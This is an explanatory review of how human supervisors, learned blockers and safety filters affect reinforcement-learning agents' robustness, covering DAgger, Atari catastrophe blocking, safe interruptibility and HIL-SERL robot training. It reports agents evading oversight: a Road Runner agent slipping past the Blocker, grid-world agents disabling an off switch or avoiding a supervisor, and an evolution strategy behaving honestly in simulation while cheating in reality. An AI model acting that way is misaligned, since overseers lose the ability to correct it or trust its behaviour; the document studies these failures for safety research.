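# Human intervention and the robustness of reinforcement learning in changing environments

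## Why a person might make a learning agent's decisions more robust

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to make a series of decisions. Researchers have applied it to games, robots, energy systems and trading. An agent usually learns under one set of conditions, often in a simulator, and then works under another, and this change can greatly reduce its performance. One remedy is to have a person, the supervisor, watch the agent. The supervisor can intervene by blocking a decision, replacing it, taking over the controls for a while, or answering when the agent asks for help.

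Interventions can help in two ways, which need separate evidence. The agent and the supervisor together may cope better with change because the supervisor catches errors before they do harm. Or the agent itself may cope better because of what it learned while a person was intervening, and keep that ability after the person leaves. Only the second helps a company that plans to run its robots unattended.

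### The parts of a learning agent

*Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation* by Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues (2023) uses the example of a household robot whose owner tells it to fetch a mug. At every step the robot is in some state, which here means what its camera shows and where its arm is. It picks an action, such as moving the gripper two centimetres to the left, then receives a new state and a reward, which is a number that scores the step. The reward might be 1 when the mug reaches the owner's hand and 0 otherwise. The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that the robot uses to pick an action in each state.

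Training adjusts the policy to maximize the total reward over the whole task, usually counting later rewards for a little less. In an example from the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.99, so a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 when it is 15 steps away and 0.84 when it is 17 steps away. The robot therefore scores better by taking the shorter route.

Many agents have a further part, the critic, which estimates how much future reward an action will bring. The simplest version of the idea puts a value V(s) on each state s and corrects it after every step:

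V(s) ← V(s) + η[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ the next state, γ the discount (0.99 above) and η the size of the correction. Over many attempts, this rule passes the value of a delivered mug back to the grasp, and then to the approach. The policy then gets a useful signal even at steps where the reward is 0.

If a robot's owner grabs its arm and guides it around a coffee table, an on-policy algorithm can't learn from those steps, because it learns only from actions that the current policy chose. An off-policy algorithm can learn from actions from any source, including human demonstrations, so the robot can store the owner's steps and train on them. Much of the work on learning from interventions relies on this property.

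### Four kinds of change

The robot in the example trained in a factory with ceramic and metal mugs, but its owner's mug is glass, and the robot crashes. A difference between the situations an agent trained on and those it meets in use is called a distribution shift. Distribution shifts take several forms, which require different kinds of help.

A brief disturbance, such as somebody bumping a robot's arm, leaves the task unchanged. *RobustRLlib* (2026), a library of tests for reinforcement learning, includes a test that pushes the torso of Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, with a force of 119 newtons for 80 milliseconds every five seconds. The agent has to withstand each push and continue its task.

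The glass mug is an unfamiliar situation. The rules of the task have not changed, and everything the robot learned about ceramic mugs is still true, but its training data contains no examples of glass.

In a lasting shift, conditions change and stay changed, as when a motor weakens or the owner's wishes turn out to differ from the ones the robot trained on. Peng and colleagues give the example of a robot trained to fetch apples for a user who would be happy with any fruit. *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (2026) distinguishes this kind of shift from mere unfamiliarity, using the example of a robot that earns 10 points for touching a certain object. If a different object appears that the robot should leave alone, the old lesson still holds and the robot must also learn a new one. If touching the original object now brings a punishment, the old lesson is wrong. A supervisor's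 stored corrections may also teach the wrong action after such a shift.

Finally, a shock can hit many agents at once. For example, a faulty update might stop every robot of one model in a city within the same minute. Each robot's problem may be ordinary, and a supervisor who looks after twenty robots could deal with any one of them. But when all twenty need help at the same moment, most have to wait because the supervisor is busy with the others.

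Real cases mix these. The survey *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026) sorts changes by what changes, their pattern over time and the evidence the agent gets of them. Evidence also affects when a supervisor can act. A person who can see that the mug is glass may step in before the crash, but if nothing shows that the motor has weakened, they will find out afterwards.

An environment is volatile if its conditions change in any of these ways during use. Robustness is how well performance holds up when conditions change, and adaptability is how quickly and fully it recovers. When a robot's motor weakens, the robot is robust if its success rate slips from 95% to 90% and stays there, and adaptable if the rate drops to 50% but returns to 95% within a week.

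Agents acting without human help could still be much more robust. *Robust Gymnasium* (2025), a benchmark of more than sixty tasks in robotics, safety and multi-agent control, disrupts agents' observations, their actions or the environment itself. Current algorithms often fell short on its harder tasks even when only one of these was disrupted.

### How small errors compound

A small error can lead to more errors because it changes the next state the agent has to act in. The effect is easiest to see in imitation learning, where a policy learns by copying an expert's demonstrations. Suppose the expert never lets a robot arm drift towards the edge of a table. The demonstrations then contain no examples of an arm near the edge, so if a slight error takes the arm there, the policy is more likely to err again.

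Suppose a task lasts T steps, each step costs between 0 and 1, and the copy picks a different action from the expert's with probability ε in the states the expert visits. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows that the copy's expected total cost can then exceed the expert's by as much as T²ε. Roughly, the copy has T chances to make an error, each with probability ε, and an error can spoil all the steps that follow, of which there may be nearly T.

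DAgger (short for dataset aggregation) adds training examples from the states that the learner itself reaches. The policy runs, and the expert labels each state it reached with the right action. A new policy is then trained on these labels and all the earlier data, and the cycle repeats. With ε now measured in the states that the learner reaches, the extra cost is at most of order uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert acts from the next step on.

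For a task of 100 steps with ε = 0.01 and u = 1, the worst-case bounds are 100 and 1. The larger bound rules out nothing here, since a policy that fails at every step also reaches 100. Ross and colleagues cite a bad case in which a predictor learns to continue a sequence from the correct previous item, but must then run on its own previous outputs. Their formula gives about 29 expected mistakes in 100 steps for a predictor that is wrong 1% of the time in training.

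Labels from the learner's own states help most when errors are recoverable, because DAgger's bound depends on u. If a wrong move takes the arm only a little off course, an expert can bring it back within a few steps and u stays small. If the wrong move drops the mug on a stone floor, no expert can undo it, u may be as large as T, and the advantage of DAgger's bound disappears.

In the racing game Super Tux Kart, Ross and colleagues had a human demonstrate steering on a track that floats in space. A policy trained only on the human's laps did not improve with more laps, because the laps were all much alike and included no examples of recovering from a mistake. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds of training, each adding one lap of about 1,000 data points. In Super Mario Bros., where the expert was a planning program, a policy trained only on the expert's demonstrations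 often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so its demonstrations did not show what to do right next to one.

The kart's track stayed the same, however, and the policy became more robust to its own errors. An outside disturbance also pushes a policy off the expert's path, and practice at recovering from errors may help it return, but these experiments did not test that.

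Foster, Block and Misra (2024) later showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that plain imitation can also reach a cost that grows only in proportion to T. Training must use the logarithmic loss, which penalises a policy for giving the expert's action a low probability. The expert must also follow a fixed, deterministic rule that the learner can represent. Without further assumptions, querying the expert online then gives no better guarantee. They still think online help probably helps in practice, for reasons that current theory is too coarse to capture.

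Errors can grow faster when actions are continuous, such as steering angles or joint movements. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that a smooth, deterministic policy copied from an expert can make errors in use that exceed its errors on the expert's data by a factor exponential in the task's length, T. This can happen even where the effects of a disturbance die out quickly. Doubling T squares this factor, whereas under the T²ε bound the factor only doubles.

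Having a person correct the learner live is one of several ways to address this problem. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, showed that adding random noise to the expert's actions during the demonstrations can be enough. The expert then has to keep recovering from small departures, so the data includes examples of how to recover. On a simulated running robot, enough noise did about as well as more elaborate methods that return to the expert repeatedly. So the robustness of a policy trained with a human corrector does not by itself show that live correction was needed, since the same hours of noisy demonstration might have been enough.

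These results concern agents trained to imitate an expert. An agent that learns by trial and error makes mistakes during training and practices recovering from them, but only under training conditions. After the environment changes, it can reach states where that practice is of little use, and its errors can then compound too.

### Three ways a person can help

The most direct help is to correct the decision now. The supervisor may replace a single decision, which is an override, or control the agent for several steps and then hand control back, which is a takeover. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, write the result as one combined policy:

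π(x) = g(x)·π_H(x) + (1 − g(x))·π_N(o)

The switch g(x) is 1 when the human has control and 0 otherwise, π_H is the human's choice, and π_N is the agent's. One good reason to expect a person to help when conditions change is that the human acts on the full situation x, while the agent gets only an observation o. For example, the owner knows that a nearly invisible outline on the table is a glass mug, but the camera image may not contain enough information for the policy to identify it. Correction works immediately, even if the agent learns nothing from it, but it stops when the person leaves.

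A person can also supply training data from the agent's own failures. This is the idea behind DAgger, and its best-known modern use is in robot arms that learn from human takeovers. In *Learning from Interventions*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2020) point out that when a driver grabs the wheel, the learner can infer that the car was in a bad situation as well as what the right action was. If the driver leaves the wheel alone, it can infer that things were good enough. Their method uses both signals to constrain the learner's value estimates. It learned to avoid collisions from a few hundred samples of expert control, about one minute of driving.

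Robustness also depends on what the person demonstrates. In *RaC* (2025), human operators provide two kinds of segment: corrections, which show how to finish a step of the task, and recoveries, which return the robot to a familiar state from which it can try again. A recovery makes no progress on the task and takes extra time, but it gives the policy a general way to deal with errors.

Third, a person can make exploration safe. An agent that learns by trial and error has to make mistakes, and some mistakes can destroy a robot. *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this protection with a grid that contains a goal worth 1 point and lava pits that carry a penalty of 200 points. When the agent tries to step into the lava, the human blocks the action. The agent stays where it was and receives a penalty at least as large as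 the lava's, so it becomes less likely to try that step again.

A human can protect an agent without knowing the task perfectly. Suppose the human's estimates of what each action is worth are wrong by at most β, and the human blocks every action that looks more than 2β worse than the best one. Abel and colleagues prove that this rule never blocks the best action and never allows one that is more than 4β worse. If the estimates are accurate to within 10 points, every allowed action is at most 40 points worse than the best, so the human blocks far worse actions such as stepping into lava. This guarantee can weaken when the environment changes, which is when the agent needs it, because a change that misleads the human about what actions are worth makes β larger.

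### Who decides when the person steps in

Either the person decides when to intervene (human-gated) or the agent does (agent-gated). The term "human-gated" goes back to Kelly and colleagues, whose HG-DAgger addresses a practical problem with DAgger. In DAgger's original form, a weighted random draw determines at every step whether the expert's action or the learner's takes effect. People steer by feeling how the vehicle responds. When control switches back and forth, the car seems to lag behind the wheel, so drivers overcorrect and their actions become poor training data. In HG-DAgger, the human takes over when the car enters an unsafe region and keeps control without interruption until it is safe again. Only those stretches become new training data.

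A human-gated system requires someone to watch all the time, and Kelly and colleagues note that their method does not suit tasks where the human cannot quickly spot danger and react. An agent-gated system removes the need for constant watching. *ThriftyDAgger* (2021) decides when to call on the human based on how novel and how risky the current state is, with a limit on the human's time.

Such a system needs a threshold. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) shows that fixing one in advance causes problems, because the policy keeps changing as it learns while the threshold stays the same. Kelly and colleagues derived their threshold from human interventions. Their agent was a set of neural networks, and they logged how much the networks disagreed each time the human took over. They then set the threshold to the average of the last quarter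 of these entries.

Both arrangements can fail when the environment changes. Human gating, where the supervisor decides when to intervene, fails if the supervisor is slow or not watching. Agent gating, where the agent decides when to ask for help, fails if the agent is confidently wrong in the new conditions and so never asks.

### Testing the pair and testing the policy

The combined formula above also shows what to measure. Testing whether the human-agent pair is robust means changing the conditions while the supervisor stays at work, with g switching as it would in real use, and comparing the result with that of the agent working alone under the same change. Testing whether the policy has become robust means setting g to 0, so that nobody can intervene, and comparing the policy with one that had the same training without the interventions. The test conditions must also differ from those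 of training. For example, in one setting in *RobustRLlib*, agents train with control delays of 20 to 60 milliseconds and face a delay of 80 milliseconds in the test.

A policy's success with assistance is a poor guide to what it can do alone, because good help masks the policy's weaknesses. *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem during training. A robot arm learns with automatic helpers and a human in reserve, and at intervals the system withdraws the helpers for a stretch of steps to see whether the policy makes progress by itself.

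They also compared an existing system, HIL-SERL, in which a human operator makes the corrections. Across five tasks, the human controlled an average of 54% of the training steps, and the trained policies then succeeded in 84% of trials. The 54% is an intervention rate, the share of steps or decisions made by the human. It measures effort, and the 84% measures skill at the tasks the robot had practised, so neither figure measures robustness.

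### When intervention does more harm than good

For the pair, a rough calculation shows what has to hold for a supervisor to be worth having. The numbers are purely illustrative. Per 1,000 decisions:

net errors avoided = policy errors × share caught × share fixed − good decisions wrongly overridden

Suppose the policy errs in 2% of its decisions. The supervisor catches 80% of the errors and corrects 90% of those, but also wrongly overrides 1% of the good decisions. Then the environment changes, and the policy's error rate rises to 10%. In one case the change doesn't affect the supervisor, and in the other it confuses the supervisor too.

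| Conditions | Errors fixed | Good decisions spoiled | Net errors avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal: 2% errors, 80% caught, 1% wrong overrides | 14.4 | 9.8 | +4.6 |
| Changed, human unaffected: 10% errors, 80% caught, 1% wrong overrides | 72 | 9 | +63 |
| Changed, human affected too: 10% errors, 40% caught, 8% wrong overrides | 36 | 72 | −36 |

A human supervisor adds little in normal conditions. The policy's good decisions outnumber its bad ones by 49 to 1, so wrongly overriding just 1.5% of the good ones would cancel the whole benefit of supervision. The supervisor is more useful in a volatile environment, when the policy deteriorates but the human's judgment does not. Together they then make 37 errors, including wrong overrides, compared with 100 for the policy alone. If the change also confuses the supervisor, they make 136 errors, which is worse than having no supervisor.

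The sum treats all errors as equally harmful, which they often are not. If a missed error wrecks the robot and a wrong override loses ten seconds, a supervisor with a negative score may still be worth having. The sum also leaves out learning, which can increase the harm a confused supervisor does. When the change affects the human, the supervisor overrides 112 decisions, 72 of which were good. An off-policy agent that stored all 112 overrides as corrections would train mostly on the supervisor's mistakes.

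## Blocking dangerous actions in Atari games, and what an overridden agent learns

In the lava grid of Abel and colleagues, a short program stood in for the human, because a real person would have slowed the training too much. Two of the same researchers then worked on an experiment with real people. In *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017), a person watched an agent learn Atari games for about four hours and blocked its dangerous actions. A classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, then learned to imitate the person's decisions and took over. The agents needed far more practice than a person could watch, so the scheme depended on the classifier being good enough to replace the human.

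### Four hours of human blocking

Nothing in an Atari game is dangerous, so Saunders and colleagues chose one outcome in each of three games to treat as a catastrophe. In Pong, a table-tennis game, the agent's paddle must not go near the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, the agent must not shoot its own defensive barriers, and in Road Runner, a chase game, it must not lose a life on the first level. A person can prevent each of these at the last moment without playing well. Losing a point in Pong would have been a poor choice because the decisive mistake often comes hundreds of frames before the point is lost.

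At each step, the person saw the game state and the agent's proposed action. If the action was catastrophic, the person sent a safe one to the game instead, and the agent received a penalty. The game ran slowly enough for the person to react. The researchers labelled every step "blocked" or "not blocked" and used this data to train a neural network called the Blocker. A missed catastrophe was worse than an unnecessary block, so they made the Blocker very cautious and relaxed it only as far as the agent needed to learn the game. The Blocker then replaced the person and supervised another 12 to 24 hours of training with the game back at full speed.

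Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With the person and then the Blocker overseeing them, they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, the death rate fell from one every 200 frames to one every 10,000.

A comparison agent received the same kind of penalty, but after the human phase nothing blocked its actions. It caused far fewer catastrophes than an agent without oversight, but it never stopped causing them. In Pong, this was because the agent forgot how bad the forbidden zone was and had to enter it now and then to relearn. Even after an agent had mastered the game, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action fluctuated between one in a billion and 0.3.

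Saunders and colleagues also counted the catastrophes that a trained Pong agent attempted while the Blocker was stopping them. The agent attempted 0.012 per episode, which suggests it would have caused roughly one catastrophe every 83 episodes with the Blocker switched off. The rate fell to 0.003 when they froze the agent's learning, and to zero when they also made the agent always take its top-rated action.

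The researchers also attached the Pong Blocker to agents with different designs, and to one that had previously earned rewards for entering the forbidden zone. It stopped every catastrophe. The Blocker was therefore robust to a change of agent, at least for a very simple danger, but the game's rules and appearance stayed the same throughout.

### How the Road Runner agent got past the Blocker

Agents that learn Road Runner often discover that by dying at the right moment they can repeat part of the first level, where they score more points than on the harder second level. The Blocker stopped the usual version of this trick, but after 16 million frames the agent found another. It ran along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the Coyote to kill it. The Blocker presumably missed this because the position looked different from the usual ones. The death rate rose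 almost to that of an agent with no oversight.

The Blocker faced a distribution shift even though the game had not changed. As the agent learned, it reached new places and went for extra points in one where the Blocker was weak. A blocker therefore has to cope with changes in the agent as well as changes in the world. A test early in training would have missed this failure because deaths were rare at first.

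Mistakes in the human labels caused some of the deaths. Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting the labels in the 20,000 frames of training data, then trained the Blocker again. Deaths fell by a factor of 20, from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001, but some remained.

### The cost of watching

The human time needed to train a Blocker is

C = t × ρ × N

where t is the time a person takes over each observation, N is the number of catastrophic examples the Blocker needs, and ρ is the number of observations the person must watch for each catastrophic one. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120, which gives about 16,000 seconds, or just under four and a half hours.

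The human had to watch for so little time because the untrained agent kept trying to enter the forbidden zone. Once it had learned to stay out, ρ rose to about 100,000. Saunders and colleagues calculate that collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days of continuous watching if the agent had been that careful from the start. They also considered Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms, where the catastrophe was a fatal fall from a ledge. Agents of the time might have needed 100 million frames to reach every room with a ledge, and watching that many frames would have taken a person at least a year. At the Pong rate of 0.8 seconds per frame, it would have taken about two and a half years without a break.

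In a volatile environment, people have to repeat some of this work after each change. If a new kind of danger appears, the Blocker needs examples of it, and a competent agent may rarely produce them. As one remedy, the researchers proposed calling the person back only when the agent gets close to unfamiliar states. Like other forms of agent gating, this could miss a new danger.

### What later safety filters have added

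The Blocker is an early example of a learned safety filter, a program that checks each action an agent proposes and replaces the dangerous ones. Many newer filters can intervene well before the last moment because they use a world model, a neural network that predicts what will happen next from a compressed camera image. Automation also reduced the human's workload in the robot-arm experiments of Lin and colleagues, where automatic helpers cut the human's share of training steps to 0.77%, compared with 54% for HIL-SERL, though the helpers did not learn by imitating human blocks.

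Unfamiliar situations are still a problem. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a simulated car whose world model was trained on data with no examples of a car entering a danger zone. When the model simulated driving into the zone, it predicted that the car would suddenly jump to a safe place. A filter that relies on such a prediction will let the car drive in.

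Their solution is to train several predictors and treat strong disagreement among them as a danger in itself. They tested it on a simulated robot arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one, over 1,000 starting positions.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Ran out of time | Actions filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known dangers only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
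| Known dangers and uncertainty | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |

The uncertainty check prevented a third of the remaining failures but made the filter intervene about five times as often. Another version, which also counted ordinary randomness as uncertainty, failed in 18% of trials but ran out of time in 28%. Seo and colleagues assume that no unknown disturbances or visual distractions appear while the robot works, which excludes many of the changes that occur in a volatile environment.

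*When World Models Lie* (2026) describes a filter that relies less on a fixed model. It compares each prediction with what the robot then observes, and becomes more cautious as the errors grow. This helps with a lasting shift, but probably less with a sudden one, since some errors must occur before the filter adjusts. A filter also can't react to anything the compressed image leaves out. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) compares three designs and finds that a separate image encoder, trained only on safety labels, works best. With it, the filter blocked the fewest safe actions and the robot reached the most goals.

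*FAITH* (2026) addresses the forgetting that affected the Pong agent. The filter keeps learning alongside the policy, and its training data retains old unsafe steps and near misses, so the filter still has examples of dangers the improved policy no longer approaches.

### Safe interruptibility

An agent may also learn the wrong lesson from being overridden. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that receives a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for fetching boxes from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts down the robot and carries it inside to keep it dry, so it receives no reward. Going outside therefore yields 0.5 on average, less than the 0.6 for sorting, and the robot learns to stay indoors, although its owner didn't want to change which job it preferred.

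They model an interruption as a temporary change to the agent's own policy:

π_θ(a|s) = θ·I(s)·π_INT(a|s) + (1 − θ·I(s))·π(a|s)

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the agent's own policy picks action a in state s, and π_INT is the policy it follows while interrupted, such as standing still. I(s) is the probability that state s calls for an interruption, and θ is the probability that that interruption takes effect. A learner is safely interruptible if, after any number of interruptions in training, its own policy π still approaches the best policy for a world without them. The interruptions must leave the agent enough chances to explore, so θ starts below 1 and rises slowly towards 1.

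Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning, a standard off-policy algorithm, is safely interruptible and that Sarsa, a standard on-policy one, is not. Both keep a table of values Q(s, a), one for each action in each state, and after every step they move the latest entry towards a target:

Q-learning: r + γ·max Q(s′, a′), taken over all possible next actions a′

Sarsa: r + γ·Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the agent actually takes next

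Suppose a delivery robot can take a long route for a reward of 8 or a short route that passes a doorway. At the doorway, the robot can continue and receive 10, or stop and receive 0. The supervisor makes it stop half the time. For simplicity, rewards are not discounted (γ = 1).

Both algorithms learn that continuing through the doorway is worth 10 and stopping is worth 0, but they pass different values back to the start of the route. Q-learning passes back the higher value, so it values the short route at 10 and keeps choosing it. Sarsa passes back the average over what happened at the doorway, 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, so the robot takes the long route and avoids the supervisor.

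While the supervisor keeps interrupting, the Sarsa robot earns 8 per trip and the Q-learning robot earns 5. If the interruptions stop for good, the Sarsa robot still earns 8 until it relearns, and the Q-learning robot earns 10. A safely interruptible policy is therefore better prepared for the supervisor to leave, but it can earn less while the supervisor is there.

This result assumes that the interruption replaces the robot's action and is not part of the environment. When the supervisor steps in, the robot must record "I stopped and got 0". If it records "I continued and got 0" instead, half of its records of continuing have a reward of 0, and Q-learning also values the short route at 5, as if the doorway were unreliable.

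Sarsa needs only a small change to become safely interruptible. The modified version computes its target with an action drawn from its own policy instead of the action the robot actually took next. In the example, that action is to continue, so the short route is again worth 10.

### Modified-action decision processes

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) extended this analysis to any process that changes an agent's actions, including safety rules and damaged motors. Reinforcement learning usually models a task as a Markov decision process, with states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving between states. The paper's modified-action version adds P_A(a | π, s), the probability that an agent with policy π takes action a in state s. With no interference, this equals π(a|s). Because P_A can depend on the whole policy, it can also describe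 a supervisor who inspects the policy before deciding whether to let the agent act.

Langlois and Everitt showed that an on-policy learner can also ignore overrides, although earlier researchers had suggested that only off-policy learners do. The modified Sarsa, which they call Virtual Sarsa, is on-policy but learns the same values as off-policy Q-learning. Ordinary Sarsa, which they call Empirical Sarsa, takes future overrides into account but ignores any override of the current action. Evolution strategies, which try many policies and favour those with the highest total reward, take account of every override that affects the reward.

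They tested the four algorithms in two small grid worlds. In one, a supervisor may stop the agent on its way to a goal unless it first disables its off switch. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left the switch alone, while Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy disabled it. In the other, a bottle of whisky gives a small reward but makes many of the agent's later actions random. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa drank the whisky, and the other two avoided it.

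An algorithm that ignores its supervisor's overrides may also ignore damage to its own controls, which is bad for a robot whose motors can weaken. A designer can make the agent treat the two differently by choosing which action it records. If it records the action it intended when its motors fail, and the action it actually took when a person overrides it, Q-learning will avoid the damage and still ignore the overrides.

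Another experiment gave agents a reason to deceive the supervisor. They could do a task in simulation or in reality, and in both, cheating earned one more point of reward than doing the task honestly. Before letting an agent act in reality, the supervisor ran its policy in simulation and stopped it if it cheated there. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa cheated everywhere, so the supervisor kept catching them. In all 100 training runs, the evolution strategy found a policy that did the task honestly in simulation and cheated in reality. Langlois and Everitt say the agents that got caught are arguably preferable, because they make the flaw in the reward obvious.

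### Removing the blocker

The proofs for Q-learning require the agent to keep trying every action in every state. An effective blocker prevents this. Suppose a blocker stops a robot every time it is about to step off the top of a staircase. The robot never falls, so unless it receives a penalty for the attempt, it has no data showing that stepping forward there is bad.

Suppose the robot moves to a building with glass stairs. The blocker, trained on concrete stairs, may not recognise them, and the policy has never had to avoid stairs by itself. A fair test would therefore include running the robot without the blocker in the old building, to see what the policy has learned, and both with and without the blocker in the new one. The tests without the blocker should take place in simulation, where a fall does no damage.

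The usual training methods can encourage this dependence. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, explain that an on-policy learner has to store the action it proposed with the outcome of the safe action that replaced it. In effect, it learns to act in a world where the filter always protects it. An off-policy learner can store the safe action instead, and *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) suggests that this may work better for off-policy learners. But the learner still doesn't see what the unsafe action would have done.

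An agent's dependence on a filter matters less if the filter always stays on. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that training behind a sufficiently permissive filter need not reduce performance if the same filter stays in use. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) also keeps the training filter in place, so that the policy can learn to work with it and avoid unnecessary overrides. Adding a filter only after training can cause problems. In a test by Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues, a small drone that had trained without a filter followed its path poorly once the filter began correcting it.

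Some policies stay safe without their filter. In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) trained simulated agents to reach a goal without hitting obstacles or walls. Their filter is a formula, with no human involved, that lowers the speed at which an agent may approach an obstacle as it gets closer. Some agents also received a safety reward, which penalised them for proposing actions the filter would have to correct. The table shows how often each kind of agent succeeded in 1,000 random layouts.

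| Training | Filter on in the test | Filter off in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and safety reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Safety reward only | – | 91.9% |
| Neither | – | 51.4% |

The first two policies looked equally good with the filter on, but with it off, the policy that had trained with the filter alone did worse than one that had never had any protection. Most of the safety that remained without the filter came from the reward, since also training with the filter raised success by only 0.8 percentage points. The gap was larger under random disturbances, at 91.7% against 87.6%, but the agents had trained with such disturbances.

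Yang and colleagues also tried the combined method on a humanoid robot. It climbed stairs 30 centimetres high without a filter, while a policy trained with neither the filter nor the safety reward stumbled on them. The robot also climbed rough and smooth concrete stairs outdoors, although it had trained in a simulator. But they did not compare the combined method with the reward alone on the robot, so it is unclear how much the training filter contributed.

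## Training robot arms with human takeovers

A person who takes over the controls can stop a bad action, as a blocker does, and also show the agent how to do the task. HIL-SERL, a system from the University of California, Berkeley, uses takeovers to train real robot arms without a simulator. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) used it to teach arms to plug memory modules into a motherboard, assemble an IKEA shelf and whip a single block out of a Jenga tower.

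### How HIL-SERL learns from takeovers

The system first needs a way to recognise success. An operator steers the arm with a 3D mouse and collects about 200 examples of the finished task and 1,000 of the unfinished task, which takes around five minutes. Using camera images, a classifier learns to tell the two apart, usually with an accuracy above 95%. During training, the classifier gives the robot a reward of 1 when the task is complete and 0 otherwise.

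The operator then demonstrates the whole task 20 to 30 times. These recordings go into the demonstration buffer, a store of training data. A separate store, the RL buffer, holds data collected while the robot practises.

Ten times a second, the policy receives camera images and readings such as the gripper's position, and chooses a movement. The operator watches and takes over when the robot gets stuck or is heading for a state it can't get out of, so the system is human-gated. The operator's steps go into both buffers, while the policy's steps go only into the RL buffer.

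Training batches are drawn equally from the two buffers, which gives the human data extra weight. The memory task produced 32,000 steps of practice. If the demonstration buffer held 4,000 steps by the end, each would be sampled eight times as often as one of the policy's own steps.

Each update moves the critic's estimate Q(s, a) towards

r + γ·Q(s′, a′), where a′ is an action drawn from the current policy

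The policy then shifts towards actions that the critic rates highly, and a bonus for varied actions keeps it exploring. For grasping tasks, another critic determines whether the gripper opens, closes or stays as it is.

The critic's target resembles the one in the modified Sarsa described earlier, because a′ comes from the policy even if the operator was in control at that moment. In principle, the estimated value of a mistake therefore excludes the benefit of the rescue that followed it. However, Luo and colleagues warn that repeated long takeovers that complete the task make the critic overestimate future rewards, which can destabilise training. They found that the policy improved faster when the operator made specific corrections and otherwise let the robot explore.

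The critic also lets the policy become better than the operator. A policy that imitates a person copies slow movements along with good ones. In HIL-SERL's memory task, each step of delay multiplies the final reward by 0.97. HIL-SERL took 4.8 seconds on average, and a policy trained by imitation took 8.3 seconds. At the start of an attempt, success after 4.8 seconds is worth about 0.23, compared with about 0.08 after 8.3 seconds.

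### HIL-SERL compared with imitation learning

For most tasks, Luo and colleagues compared HIL-SERL with HG-DAgger, which also uses human takeovers but trains the policy to imitate them. Both methods had the same number of training episodes and a similar number of interventions. Takeovers were impractical for Jenga and for flipping an object in a pan, so the comparison policies for those tasks imitated 50 and 200 demonstrations, respectively.

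HIL-SERL succeeded in all 100 test trials on every task in the table.

| Task | HIL-SERL training time | Success with imitation | Time per attempt: imitation | Time per attempt: HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert memory module | 1.5 h | 29% | 8.3 s | 4.8 s |
| Install solid-state drive | 1 h | 79% | 6.7 s | 3.3 s |
| Pick up and plug in USB cable | 2.5 h | 26% | 13.4 s | 6.7 s |
| Clip cable in place | 1.25 h | 95% | 7.2 s | 4.2 s |
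| IKEA shelf, first side panel | 2 h | 77% | 6.5 s | 2.7 s |
| IKEA shelf, second side panel | 1.75 h | 79% | 5.0 s | 2.4 s |
| IKEA shelf, top panel | 1 h | 35% | 8.9 s | 2.4 s |
| Fit part to car dashboard | 2 h | 41% | 20.3 s | 8.8 s |
| Pass object between two arms | 2.5 h | 79% | 16.1 s | 13.6 s |
| Fit timing belt | 6 h | 2% | 9.1 s | 7.2 s |
| Whip out Jenga block | 1.25 h | 8% | – | – |
| Flip object in pan | 1 h | 46% | 3.9 s | 3.8 s |

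In a longer test, robots assembled the whole shelf in ten out of ten attempts with HIL-SERL and in one out of ten with imitation. The policies ran without human corrections in these tests, although people reset the scene by hand between trials in some tasks. A hundred successes in a row would be plausible even for a policy that fails up to about 3% of the time.

Both methods had similar human help on most tasks, so the gap between them shows the advantage of reinforcement learning over imitation, but not how much the human contributed. To measure that, Luo and colleagues trained further versions of the system on three tasks.

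| Training | Memory module | Car dashboard | Object flipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with no human data | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Reinforcement learning with 200 demonstrations but no takeovers | 48% | 0% | 100% |
| Imitation learning with takeovers | 29% | 41% | – |
| HIL-SERL | 100% | 100% | 100% |

On the memory and dashboard tasks, takeovers helped far more than a tenfold increase in demonstrations. Object flipping is a quick, practised movement and didn't need takeovers. But inserting a part requires constant small adjustments, and a person can show the robot how to make them from whatever position it has reached.

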